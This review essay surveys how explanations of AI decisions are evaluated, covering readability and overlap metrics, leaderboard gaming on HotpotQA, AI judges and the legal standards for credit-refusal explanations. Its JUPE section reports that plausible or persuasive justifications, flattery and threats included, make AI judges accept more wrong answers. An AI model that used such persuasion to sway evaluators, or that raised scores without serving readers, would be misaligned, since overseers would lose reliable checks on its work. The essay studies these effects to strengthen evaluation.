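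A related formula converts the same two counts into a US school grade. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, applied it to explanations of answers to questions about pictures. They had deliberately attached some of the explanations to the wrong question. These mismatched explanations scored grade 10.6, within the range for correctly matched ones (9.9 to 11.2). Four people who read a small sample did notice the difference, rating the mismatched explanations 4.1 out of 5 for readability and 1.9 for coherence, compared with about 4.8 and 4.5 for the others.

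A better readability score doesn't guarantee better ratings, either. In Wardatzky and colleagues' film study, people tended to prefer the harder texts.

### Comparing a text with a human-written one

Other proxy scores, such as BLEU, count the words and phrases that an explanation shares with a human-written reference. Suppose a loan officer's reference is "Your debt is too high". A simple word count would give the false sentence "Your debt is too low" 80%, because four of its five words appear in the reference, but would give the good paraphrase "You owe too much" only 25%, because just one of its four words does.

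Newer scores compare meanings instead of spellings. BERTScore represents each word by a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so "owe" can count as close to "debt". BLEURT uses a language model trained to compare two texts.

In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) tested how well such scores match people's opinions. They asked 85 people to explain three diagrams of how events affect one another's probability. In one, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Other people rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity, and the top-rated explanations became the references. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the ratings.

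| Score | What it compares | Informativeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | Single words | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| BLEU-4 | Phrases of up to four words | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| METEOR | Matching words | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared sequence of words | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | Meanings of words in context | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| BLEURT | Whole texts, with a trained model | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Even the best correlation, 0.39, accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ratings. This is partly because the ratings vary too much from person to person for any score to match them closely. Even after Clinciu and colleagues dropped the explanations that divided their raters, agreement on the rest was only 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity, where 1 is perfect.

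But some of the errors clearly come from the automatic scores. People gave "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" 2 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity, yet its BLEU-1 score was 0.28. That was higher than the 0.19 for "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake", which people gave 7 for both. A single score also can't show which quality a text lacks. People gave "The grass is getting wet" 7 for clarity but only 1.5 for informativeness, because it leaves out the rain and the sprinkler in the diagram.

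Kayser and colleagues found even weaker correlations the same year. Schuff and colleagues report that the Kayser study tested ten scores on explanations of answers about pictures, and that the best score's correlation averaged 0.29 across three data sets. Neither study is evidence about faithfulness. Clinciu and colleagues used texts that explained a diagram everyone could see, and no AI system had made a decision that needed explaining.

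### A leaderboard score that lost its value

A weak score does more harm when researchers compete to raise it. HotpotQA is a set of questions with a leaderboard, a public ranking of the systems that answer them. Each system receives a question and extracts from ten Wikipedia articles. It has to give an answer and select the sentences that support it, and these sentences serve as its explanation. The leaderboard compares them with sentences that people marked as the right ones. *Precision* is the share of the selected sentences that are right, *recall* is the share of the right sentences that the system selected, and F1 combines the two:

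F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

One question is about the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. To check the answer, the reader needs two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and one giving the Kalahari's area as 900,000 square kilometres. One system gave the right answer but selected only the sentence about Ghanzi's location, along with an irrelevant one about its size. Precision and recall are both one half, so F1 is 0.5. A system that selected the sentence with the area and one irrelevant sentence would also get 0.5, but its reader could at least see where the number came from.

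Schuff and colleagues had 75 online workers rate the output of ten real systems from the leaderboard and five synthetic ones, with five workers assigned to each system. The synthetic systems covered extreme cases, such as right answers with randomly chosen sentences. Each worker saw 25 questions and rated, among other things, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct and whether it helped them understand how the system had found it.

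Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. The leaderboard's main score, which applies F1 to answers and sentences together, correlated moderately with how well people felt they understood how the system had found its answer. A further analysis grouped the scores and ratings that tended to rise and fall together. The scores for answers were in the same group as people's ratings of whether the answers were correct, so those scores seem to measure correctness. The main score was not in the same group as any human rating.

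Schuff and colleagues also compared systems from successive twelve-month periods and found that the correlation between the main score and the ratings fell from moderate to low, and became negative for some ratings. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Developers can raise a score in ways that don't help readers, and as they work on it more, a larger share of its increase may come from such changes.

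This evidence for a decline is suggestive at best. The ten real systems were spread over several years, so any twelve-month period includes only a few. Each worker saw only one system, so a system with five generous raters would have looked better than it was. The later systems may also have been so similar in quality that their order in the ratings was mostly chance, which would lower the correlation even if nobody had exploited the score. These explanations were also sentences copied from Wikipedia, and a system that writes its own sentences has many more ways to exploit a score.

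### How well AI judges agree with people

An AI judge needs no reference text and can grade any quality described in a prompt. Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with GPT-3.5 in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*. They chose 300 human-written explanations of why one sentence follows from another, why a political claim is true or false, or why a post is hateful. Three trained graduate students and the model each rated every explanation from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The model took two hours and cost $2, compared with 30 hours and $450 for the students.

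The model's agreement with the students depended on how many categories the scale had. The figures below are F1 scores, where 1 means the model put every explanation in the same category as the students did.

| Scale | Lowest to highest agreement |
|---|---|
| Low or high | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Low, moderate or high | 0.64 to 0.90 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.36 to 0.58 |

The top row is less impressive than it looks, because most of the explanations were good. On the hateful posts, the model reached 0.97 for informativeness and 0.95 for clarity, but rating every explanation "high" would have scored about the same. The model did better than that baseline on the sentence pairs, by 0.28 for informativeness. When the researchers showed it two explanations and asked which was better, it was slightly worse than people on informativeness and slightly better on clarity.

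AI judges have become more capable since GPT-3.5. *Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs’ Commonsense Reasoning Abilities* (Brassard, 2025) found that their ratings of explanations correlated highly, though not perfectly, with the majority view of five people, but that the wording of the prompt still affected the judges too much. So if a lender changes its grading prompt between two versions of a letter, it can't tell whether the letter or the prompt changed the score.

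Matching human ratings is also a limited goal, because people tend to rate longer explanations higher and often can't spot invented reasons. An AI judge that copied their ratings exactly would have the same faults.

### An AI judge that rates eight qualities

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations of predictions about, for example, tumours, house prices and customers likely to leave a phone company. The explanations came from five common methods, including SHAP and LIME, and were usually short lists of features and numbers. GPT-5.4 rated each explanation four times, once each in the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user.

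| Quality | Mean rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 5.70 |
| Simplicity | 5.03 |
| Overall interpretability | 4.82 |
| Faithfulness | 4.23 |
| Enough information to judge the prediction | 4.09 |
| Help in trusting the model to the right degree | 3.77 |
| Transparency | 3.03 |
| Actionability | 2.89 |

The pattern fits the idea that a text can be easy to read without being transparent or useful. The pattern may be real, but it comes from a language model's judgments, and the evidence that such judgments are accurate is mixed.

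The researchers also had 48 participants rate explanations of two models' predictions about the same phone customer. Across four text explanations and eight qualities, the participants' average ratings had a correlation of 0.693 with those of the judge, GPT-5.4. Because this figure pools the qualities, it would be high if people and GPT-5.4 both rated nearly everything high for clarity and low for transparency, even if they disagreed about which explanation was clearer. Within single qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.000 for simplicity and transparency to −0.894 for actionability. Each of these figures is based on only four explanations, and two unrelated rankings of four items match perfectly about once in 24 attempts, so the study can't show which qualities GPT-5.4 judges well.

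A more basic problem with the faithfulness rating is that the judge did not give higher ratings to explanations that did better in a test on the models themselves. For this test, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues removed the features that an explanation ranked highest and measured how much the model's output changed, much as Banerjee and colleagues masked quoted words. The correlation between the test results and the judge's faithfulness ratings was −0.127.

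GPT-5.4 had little chance of judging faithfulness accurately, because it saw a description of the case and the explanation but could not run the model. It knew which method had produced each explanation, and the method accounted for about 87% of the variation in its faithfulness ratings. It may have been repeating what people commonly write about SHAP and LIME. The ratings also correlated strongly (0.66 to 0.75) with how stable an explanation remained when the input changed slightly. But SHAP was both more stable and higher rated than LIME, and that difference alone could produce the correlation. Stability also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since an explanation can be consistently wrong about the model.

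The four roles need checking too. GPT-5.4 gave lower ratings for simplicity when it played an end user without technical knowledge, which is plausible. But the comparison with people used the average over all four roles, so we don't know whether the end-user ratings resemble those of actual end users. AI judges were also an uncertain substitute for people in the decision experiment with energy forecasts.

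### Plausible explanations and laxer judges

AI judges often grade an answer together with its explanation. Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, JUPE, to test whether the explanation affects the verdict on the answer. They collected 180 questions about charts, medical images and pictures that models often misread. GPT-5.4 mini got 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen AI judges then looked at each picture, question and answer, and rated the answer "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" or "definitely correct".

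The judges saw the same answers with either no accompanying text, a plain justification written after the answer, the reasoning trace that GPT-5.4 mini had produced with the answer, or a text written to persuade with one of 41 techniques, such as flattery or threats. The table gives averages for the 14 judges.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Verdicts that were right |
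|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | 58% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 57% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | 56% |
| Persuasive text | 29.9% | 12.6% | 57% |

Plain justifications lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and reasoning traces lowered it by 13.8. Persuasive texts had no greater effect than plain ones. Threats worked about as well as dense information, and the amount of rhetoric in a text was unrelated to its effect. A developer can therefore mislead a judge unintentionally by writing ordinary, honest-sounding explanations.

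Accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also rejected fewer correct answers. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice that the judges had become worse at catching errors. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, even became more accurate, although it rejected fewer wrong answers than before.

A judge can reject fewer wrong answers for two different reasons. It may have a laxer standard, which means that it accepts more answers of every kind, like an examiner who lowers the pass mark. Or it may discriminate worse, which means that it has become less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues separated the two with formulas from signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no judgements:

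discrimination = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

standard = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of correct answers rejected)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A lower standard means that the judge accepts answers more readily. With the averages from the table, a plain justification lowers the standard from −0.46 to −0.84, while discrimination goes from 0.54 to 0.61. When the researchers calculated both measures for each judge separately, the standard fell by 0.39 on average and discrimination rose by 0.04, a rise that could be chance. The explanations made the judges more lenient but not clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Many people in the decision experiments reacted similarly, accepting more right and more wrong advice when it came with an explanation.

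Cai and colleagues also gave the judges empty passages that spoke of "carefully examining the image" without mentioning anything in it, which made them slightly stricter. Explanations borrowed from a different question made them much stricter, raising the share of correct answers they rejected by 30.7 percentage points. So an explanation seems to persuade an AI judge only if it gives some specific support for the answer. In Eiband and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people trusted a system about equally with real and empty explanations.

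The effect appeared even when a judge had seemed certain. After calling a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a judge accepted the same answer in 36% to 39% of cases when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the empty passages were added. Another test used easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer 93% of these questions correctly themselves, but persuasive texts still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

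Two of the 14 judges did not accept more wrong answers when explanations were added. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with one. It was also the best of the 14 at telling right answers from wrong ones without explanations. GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%, but it had missed most of the errors without explanations, and empty passages also made it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a second set of pictures, plausible explanations did sway Luna, so this result depends on the material.

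A judge that has become too lenient should be easier to correct than one that has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because it still has the information it needs and only has to be stricter. Cai and colleagues tested this by telling ten judges to be conservative about accepting answers. The instruction raised the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by a quarter on average. Gemma 3-12B improved by 22.7 percentage points and became stricter than it had been without explanations, but InternVL3.5-8B got slightly worse. Telling the judges to work out their own answer first helped about half as much on average.

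JUPE tested its judges under difficult conditions. Even without explanations, only 58% of their verdicts were right, and the researchers had set the commercial models to use as little reasoning as possible. Explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the researchers asked judges to reason before giving a verdict. The effect was larger when the answer and explanation formed a single passage, as in most chatbot replies.

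### Suitable uses

Automatic scores are suitable for sorting many texts by qualities that are visible on the page. The lender could use a readability formula to find letters with long sentences and an AI judge to find those that are probably unclear. Sorting letters roughly into good and bad is safer than relying on small differences on a seven-point scale. The lender would first have to compare the judge's ratings with those of a sample of real applicants, separately for each quality, because ratings that match on clarity may not match on usefulness.

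An AI judge can also check whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with a record of the decision. With the lender's scoring sheet, it can flag a letter that lists 18 points for the applicant's debt when the sheet lists 10. No such record exists for a chatbot's answer, so a judge that sees only the chatbot's explanation can't make this comparison, and its rating will probably depend on how sensible the explanation sounds.

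When grading answers, the judge should give its verdict before it sees the explanation. Otherwise a system could appear more accurate only because it justifies its mistakes well. Cai and colleagues also recommend reporting results for right and wrong answers separately.

No automatic score in these studies measured whether readers acted more successfully, such as whether an applicant's next application was approved. A lender could use a score to choose which letters to test on applicants. If it then rewrote its letters to raise the score, it would have to repeat the test, because the first test would only have shown that the score worked for letters that nobody had written to raise it.

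## Legal cases: how much simplification courts and regulators accept

When someone complains that a company refused them without properly saying why, a court has to decide whether the explanation was good enough, a question researchers can leave open. Rulings and official rules therefore show how much simplification institutions accept in practice.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with an Austrian customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet, a firm that sells credit assessments.

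CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court and argued that it didn't have to tell her more because of a trade secret. It had given her a score and stated that certain "socio-demographic" data about her had equal weight in it. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this didn't let her understand how the firm had arrived at the score. Dun & Bradstreet still gave her nothing more, and the city council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough.

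CK sued again, and the administrative court in Vienna noticed that the score and other information she had received suggested very good credit, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't pay €10 a month. The "equal weighting" explanation was easy to read, but there were clear signs that it didn't describe the decision.

The Vienna court asked an expert what a proper explanation would contain. The expert listed the personal data the firm had used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value CK got for each factor, and the ranges of data that get the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of the scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could compare the explanation with the system's actual outputs, much as researchers do in prediction tests. The judges feared that without such a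 check any company could give false explanations, and they asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

### Concise, intelligible and true

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. To interpret "meaningful", the Court of Justice of the European Union compared translations. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use a word for "useful" and the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", while the German and English words can refer to either how intelligible or how valuable the information is. The Court held that these meanings complement one another. A company's explanation must therefore be both readable and useful.

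The explanation also has to be faithful. The Court described a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result. If the Vienna court confirms the mismatch in CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain why the real assessment differed from the result it gave her.

A company can't meet these requirements just by providing a complex formula or describing every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court thus rejected the kind of complete but unreadable explanation that Gilpin and colleagues described. It did not forbid companies to add the formula, and the hypothetical lender's sum of four numbers is not complex. However complicated the calculation is, the person must be able to understand which of their data went into it. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union,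 2025), adds that the person must also be able to understand how the company used those data.

The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company could follow this suggestion and still give such a counterfactual explanation in a true but unhelpful form, such as that no single improvement would have been enough. The lender's letter should therefore include at least one combination of improvements that would have been enough.

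According to the Court, the main purpose of the right is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. An omission that hides a possible objection defeats that purpose. The lender's short letter probably fails this standard because it omits three of the four factors. The long letter names all four but omits the pass mark, so nobody can see why 40 points led to a refusal.

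The lender's two sentences of advice, which gave the pass mark and a way to reach it, might be enough if the lender first added, "We scored your income, debt, credit history and postcode." The applicant would then know that postcode affects the score.

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service firms that it expected answers to meet a high standard. It said that a general description of the scoring method would probably not suffice and that the answer had to concern the individual's own case. A lender that sent every refused applicant the same accurate paragraph about its four factors would therefore probably fall short. The authority also pointed out that it can impose fines.

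### Who checks whether the explanation is true

The Court did not require every explanation to include everything on the expert's list. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

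The judgment doesn't require that CK be able to verify the explanation herself. The official review is meant to balance her interests against the firm's, but it can also give the formula to someone able to test it. Under the GDPR, authorities can demand all the information they need for their work. They could change one item in CK's data, have the firm recalculate the score and check whether the new score fits the explanation.

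This arrangement doesn't rely on recipients to spot false explanations, but somebody at the authority has to run the test.

### US refusal notices

American law allows shorter explanations. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", as quoted in WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*, a law firm's summary. The usual notice with up to four short reasons is enough, and lenders don't have to describe their procedure or say what would have changed the result.

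Lenders can't choose the reasons freely. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system must name factors the system actually scored and can't leave out a principal one. US law puts faithfulness before plausibility in this respect, because the lender must give the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness (the commentary's example is the age of a car).

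The choice of comparison determines which reasons count as principal. The commentary allows several methods, including comparing the applicant with people who only just passed. This example uses invented averages for those people.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Points below the maximum | Average of people who just passed | Points below that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 | 12 | 21 | 3 |
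| Debt | 10 | 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Credit history | 10 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Postcode | 2 | 18 | 16 | 14 |

Compared with a perfect score, debt lowered the applicant's score most, with postcode just behind. Compared with the scores of people who narrowly got a loan, postcode lowered it far more than anything else, because many of those people also had substantial debts. Postcode is a principal reason in both comparisons, so the short letter would probably break the rule. The long letter would probably satisfy it. A notice that gave only "debt" and "postcode" might also satisfy it, but its reader could still make the mistake of clearing only the debt.

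### Ticking the nearest box

Regulation B comes with sample forms on which lenders can tick ready-made reasons for refusing credit. These are short and familiar, but they may not include the reason a newer system used. Suppose a system rejects an applicant because of their postcode, and the lender ticks "length of residence" because it seems closest. This reason is plausible and easy to understand. The applicant might stay at the same address for another year before reapplying, even though the system ignores length of residence. The lender should have written the real reason in the space for other reasons.

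The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer lending, addressed both problems in guidance documents called circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), it told lenders that they must give accurate and specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), issued in 2023 but officially published the following year, it warned them not to rely on a sample reason that doesn't match the real one.

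Neither circular is still in force. The agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports the agency's reasoning that nobody was entitled to rely on guidance that went beyond the law, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it was needed to reduce the compliance burden.

The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which did not change when the circulars interpreting it were withdrawn. A lender that ticks the wrong box is still at risk, though the CFPB no longer has a current document describing that risk.

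These rules also assume that the lender knows the reasons for its model's decisions. A lender using a points system does, but one using a complex model has to estimate them, usually by feature attribution, and can report a wrong reason in good faith.

### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, so it may not help a loan applicant if a loan officer makes a genuine decision after seeing the system's score. Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the current text on its page *Article 86*. It covers decisions made "on the basis of the output" of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organization that used the system for "clear and meaningful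 explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a leasing industry notice. The short letter would probably fail under Article 86 too, because it gives only one of the four factors and so doesn't cover the main elements. The long letter covers them but omits the system's role. It would need a sentence such as "A computer calculated your score, and a loan officer reviewed it and made the decision."

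Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that the right under Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since amended the AI Act, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date did not change. The amendment made no exception for Article 86, so the right has formally applied since that date.

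But an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For systems in Annex III, those rules, including the ones that classify a system as high-risk, now start on 2 December 2027. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is unclear whether anyone can enforce it before then.

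Older systems get a further exemption. If a system is on the market before December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private lender that never redesigns its older system may never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

### An enforceable minimum

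Legal rules set a rough but enforceable threshold for how much simplification is acceptable, which most research measures lack. Dun & Bradstreet can't defend "equal weighting" by showing that customers find it clear, nor can a US lender defend a false reason by showing that applicants accept it.

The judgment contains no evidence on whether explanations that meet the legal standard help people. The judges interpreted "intelligible" from the wording and purpose of the law, without testing any text on phone customers. The three-sentence letter could satisfy a court even if half of a lender's applicants misread it. The lender would need to run a prediction test with real applicants to find out how many do.

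Enforcement can also be too slow to be useful. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian federal court had found in CK's favour, and it left the Vienna court to decide the dispute.

Courts also see only the explanations that people complain about. CK had reason to be suspicious because she was refused despite a good score. The lender's short letter contains no such contradiction, so the most convincing false explanations may be the least likely to reach a judge.

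## Criteria and protocols proposed in place of a single rating

A court can act only after somebody complains, so the lender has to catch a convincing but false letter before sending it. Researchers have proposed many ways to test explanations more thoroughly than a single rating does. Most of these proposals are reasoned advice, and only a few include an experiment.

### Checking the truth before the style

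Herman proposes countering raters' biases by writing an explanation in two steps. The developer first produces the most faithful account possible in terms that a person could in principle understand, without trying to shorten it, and then adapts it to its readers. Herman's example is a decision tree with 40 levels, which nobody could take in, so the developer cuts everything below the tenth level.

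Each step then gets its own test. Software can measure how well the full tree matches the original model, and only the adaptation needs to be tested with people. Anyone can also compare the two versions to see what the developer removed. The hypothetical lender's scoring sheet is already a full account, but a chatbot's developer has nothing comparable to start from.

Herman also suggests writing the reader's expectations into the formula that software minimizes when it generates an explanation. The added term is

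C × sum of (output the reader expects − output the explanation implies)²

where C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly readers trust their own judgement over the explanation. The larger C is, the more the explanation moves towards what readers already believe. This looks like the very bias Herman warns about, but here the developer can see it and set C to zero. Herman admits that no list of such traits would be complete, that recording what people know is expensive, and that formulas with several aims are hard to optimize. The paper tests neither proposal.

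Jacovi and Goldberg give evaluators five rules. Evaluators should state whether they are measuring faithfulness or plausibility. They shouldn't measure faithfulness by people's opinions of the explanation, by reference answers that people supplied, or by how well people do a task with the system's help. They should test models that are supposedly understandable by design as strictly as any other. Jacovi and Goldberg reject opinions because people who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

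That argument applies only to judges who see just the text. The lender's staff understand the scoring system and write letters for people who don't, so they can compare a letter with the scoring sheet. People without that knowledge can still take part in the evaluation, since Jacovi and Goldberg list prediction tests among the ways to check whether an explanation matches a model's decisions.

They also identify three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, and the lender's system shows how each can fail:

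- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. A system that uses income and one that uses postcodes could agree on every application in the lender's files.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only when its reasoning is similar, and the reverse. Applicants with 64 and 65 points get opposite decisions by the same rule.
- Each part of the input contributes independently. Clearing the debt gets this applicant a loan only if something else improves too.

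An explanation that fails a test may still be faithful if the assumption behind the test doesn't hold for the model. Jacovi and Goldberg leave it to others to define when an explanation is faithful enough for practical use.

### How much text is enough

Gilpin and colleagues want evaluators to assess an explanation method across the range from its simplest output to its most complete. They call an explanation more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behavior in more situations, so in the lender's case an evaluator can count those situations.

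Suppose each of the applicant's four factors can either rise to full marks or stay as it is. That gives 16 versions of the application, eight of them with the postcode unchanged. The table shows how many decisions a careful reader would predict correctly from each of three letters if they assumed that any factor the letter omits doesn't matter.

| Letter | Postcode unchanged (8 versions) | All 16 versions |
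|---|---|---|
| "You were refused because your debt is too high" | 7 | 12 |
| Two sentences of advice, with the pass mark and the effect of clearing the debt | 8 | 12 |
| The long letter, with the pass mark added | 8 | 16 |

The short letter gets seven out of eight, but its one error is about clearing only the debt, which is what the letter encourages the applicant to do. The advice removes this error. Its remaining errors all involve the postcode, and only the long letter removes those. An evaluator who tested only one version, or looked only at the totals in the last column, would not see which errors each addition removes.

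Gilpin and colleagues point out that software can easily assess simplified models such as LIME by counting their features and measuring how often they agree with the original model. There is no ready-made scale for the complexity of sentences.

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, built a scale for texts about formulas. They used software that searches for a formula to fit a set of data. One copy of Llama 3 8B, a small language model, then described the formula in words, and another copy tried to write down the formula from the description alone. The researchers measured the gap between the two:

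gap = largest difference between the outputs of the original and recovered formulas

They checked 200 inputs. If the gap was too large, the first copy wrote a more detailed description. The five levels of detail ranged from a sentence about the overall trend to an account of every term, and the search stopped at the first level where the gap was small enough.

The method found a sufficient description in 84.0% of 250 runs. The success rate ranged from 62.0% on the hardest of five data sets to 100% on the easiest, where the formula was one number multiplied by another. Most successes came at the second level, where the instructions were to give each term and the direction of its effect. On one data set, 90.0% of the runs succeeded even though the formulas fitted the data badly, so a text can describe a model faithfully even when the model is bad.

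The result is weaker evidence for short explanations than it seems. Directions alone can't determine most formulas, since "the output rises with income" is true whether the model doubles income or triples it. Many of the successful second-level texts must therefore have contained more than the instructions asked for, probably the numbers. The levels describe what the researchers requested, and the researchers didn't report how long or difficult the resulting texts were. When the second copy's first attempt was wrong, it could also get a prompt stating the size of its error, which no ordinary reader would have. Mayrhuber and colleagues leave a study with people to future work.

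Their standard is also stricter than most readers need. It requires a description good enough to recover the whole formula. Even the lender's long letter would fail, because it doesn't explain how an income becomes 18 points, but an applicant can plan a new application without knowing that.

### Choosing a study that fits the claim

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

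| Type of evaluation | Participants and task | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, real task | Refused applicants use the letter and reapply |
| Human-grounded | People, simplified task | Volunteers read a made-up file and predict decisions |
| Functionally grounded | No people, a proxy score | Software counts the words or factors in each letter |

Application-grounded studies give the strongest evidence because they test the system on its intended task. To evaluate homework hints, researchers should check whether students do better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest measuring how much explanations written by people help, as a baseline. The lender, for example, could compare its software's letters with letters written by an experienced loan officer.

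Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxy scores most suitable once studies with people have validated them. They also accept such scores when a method is still immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

Researchers seldom run the strongest kind of study. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) attributes this to how long such studies take and how specific each one is to its application. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. Of these papers, 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies involved domain experts, so only about one paper in twenty reported a test with such experts.

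Doshi-Velez and Kim's three types of evaluation don't correspond to the qualities an explanation can have. Human-grounded studies involve people and a simple task, but their examples include both prediction tests, which measure what readers can do with a text, and asking people which of two explanations is better, which measures what they like. An evaluator who reports only that a study was "human-grounded" leaves out which of these it measured, which is more important than the type of study.

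It is also unclear when a cheap study predicts the result of an expensive one. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table with real tasks in the rows, explanation methods in the columns and people's performance in the cells. Software could then look for patterns showing which tasks have similar needs. They concede that this would be expensive because every cell requires a study. Herman objects that the patterns would also reflect the biases of whoever chose the methods, tasks and measures, unless the table covered all of them evenly.

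Schuff and colleagues offer guidelines for checking that proxy scores remain valid. They recommend that evaluators compare each score with people's behavior or ratings, and repeat the comparison periodically in case developers have learned to exploit the score. A new task has too few systems for this comparison, so evaluators must at first use the score without knowing whether it works. Evaluators should also study people directly, recording their performance and time as well as their opinions, and collect comments. One participant in the HotpotQA study commented that they treated every answer as wrong until the system proved it right. Evaluators need to know this to interpret the participant's ratings, but could not have learned it from the ratings themselves.

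Finally, evaluators shouldn't average the results. Schuff and colleagues rank systems in groups instead. One system beats another outright if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The top group contains every system that no other system beats outright. The evaluator then removes that group and repeats the procedure to find the next group.

Schuff and colleagues tried this on 15 HotpotQA systems, using people's ratings and completion times. The top group had eight members. One had ranked 63rd on the official leaderboard, and another was an artificial system that gave random answers with the correct supporting sentences. A system with a serious fault can evidently reach the top group if it does well enough on another measure. Schuff and colleagues warn that developers could exploit this, and that with many measures and few systems, nearly every system ends up in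 one group. The lender would face the same difficulty. Its short letter is easier to read and its long letter is more complete, so neither would rank above the other and the lender would still have to choose.

### Lists of qualities

Several groups have listed the qualities a good explanation should have. Nauta and colleagues give the most thorough list, with twelve properties drawn from earlier work. The questions below apply these properties to the lender's letters.

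| Property | Question for the lender |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Are these the system's real reasons? |
| Completeness | How much of the scoring does the letter cover? |
| Consistency | Do identical applications get identical letters? |
| Continuity | Do nearly identical applications get similar letters? |
| Contrastivity | Can the reader see why the result was a refusal and not an approval? |
| Covariate complexity | Will the reader understand the factors and how they interact? |
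| Compactness | Is the letter short and free of repetition? |
| Composition | Do the format and wording make it clear? |
| Confidence | Does it include how certain the system or the explanation is? |
| Context | Does it suit the reader's needs and knowledge? |
| Coherence | Does it fit what the reader already believes? |
| Controllability | Can the reader question or correct it? |

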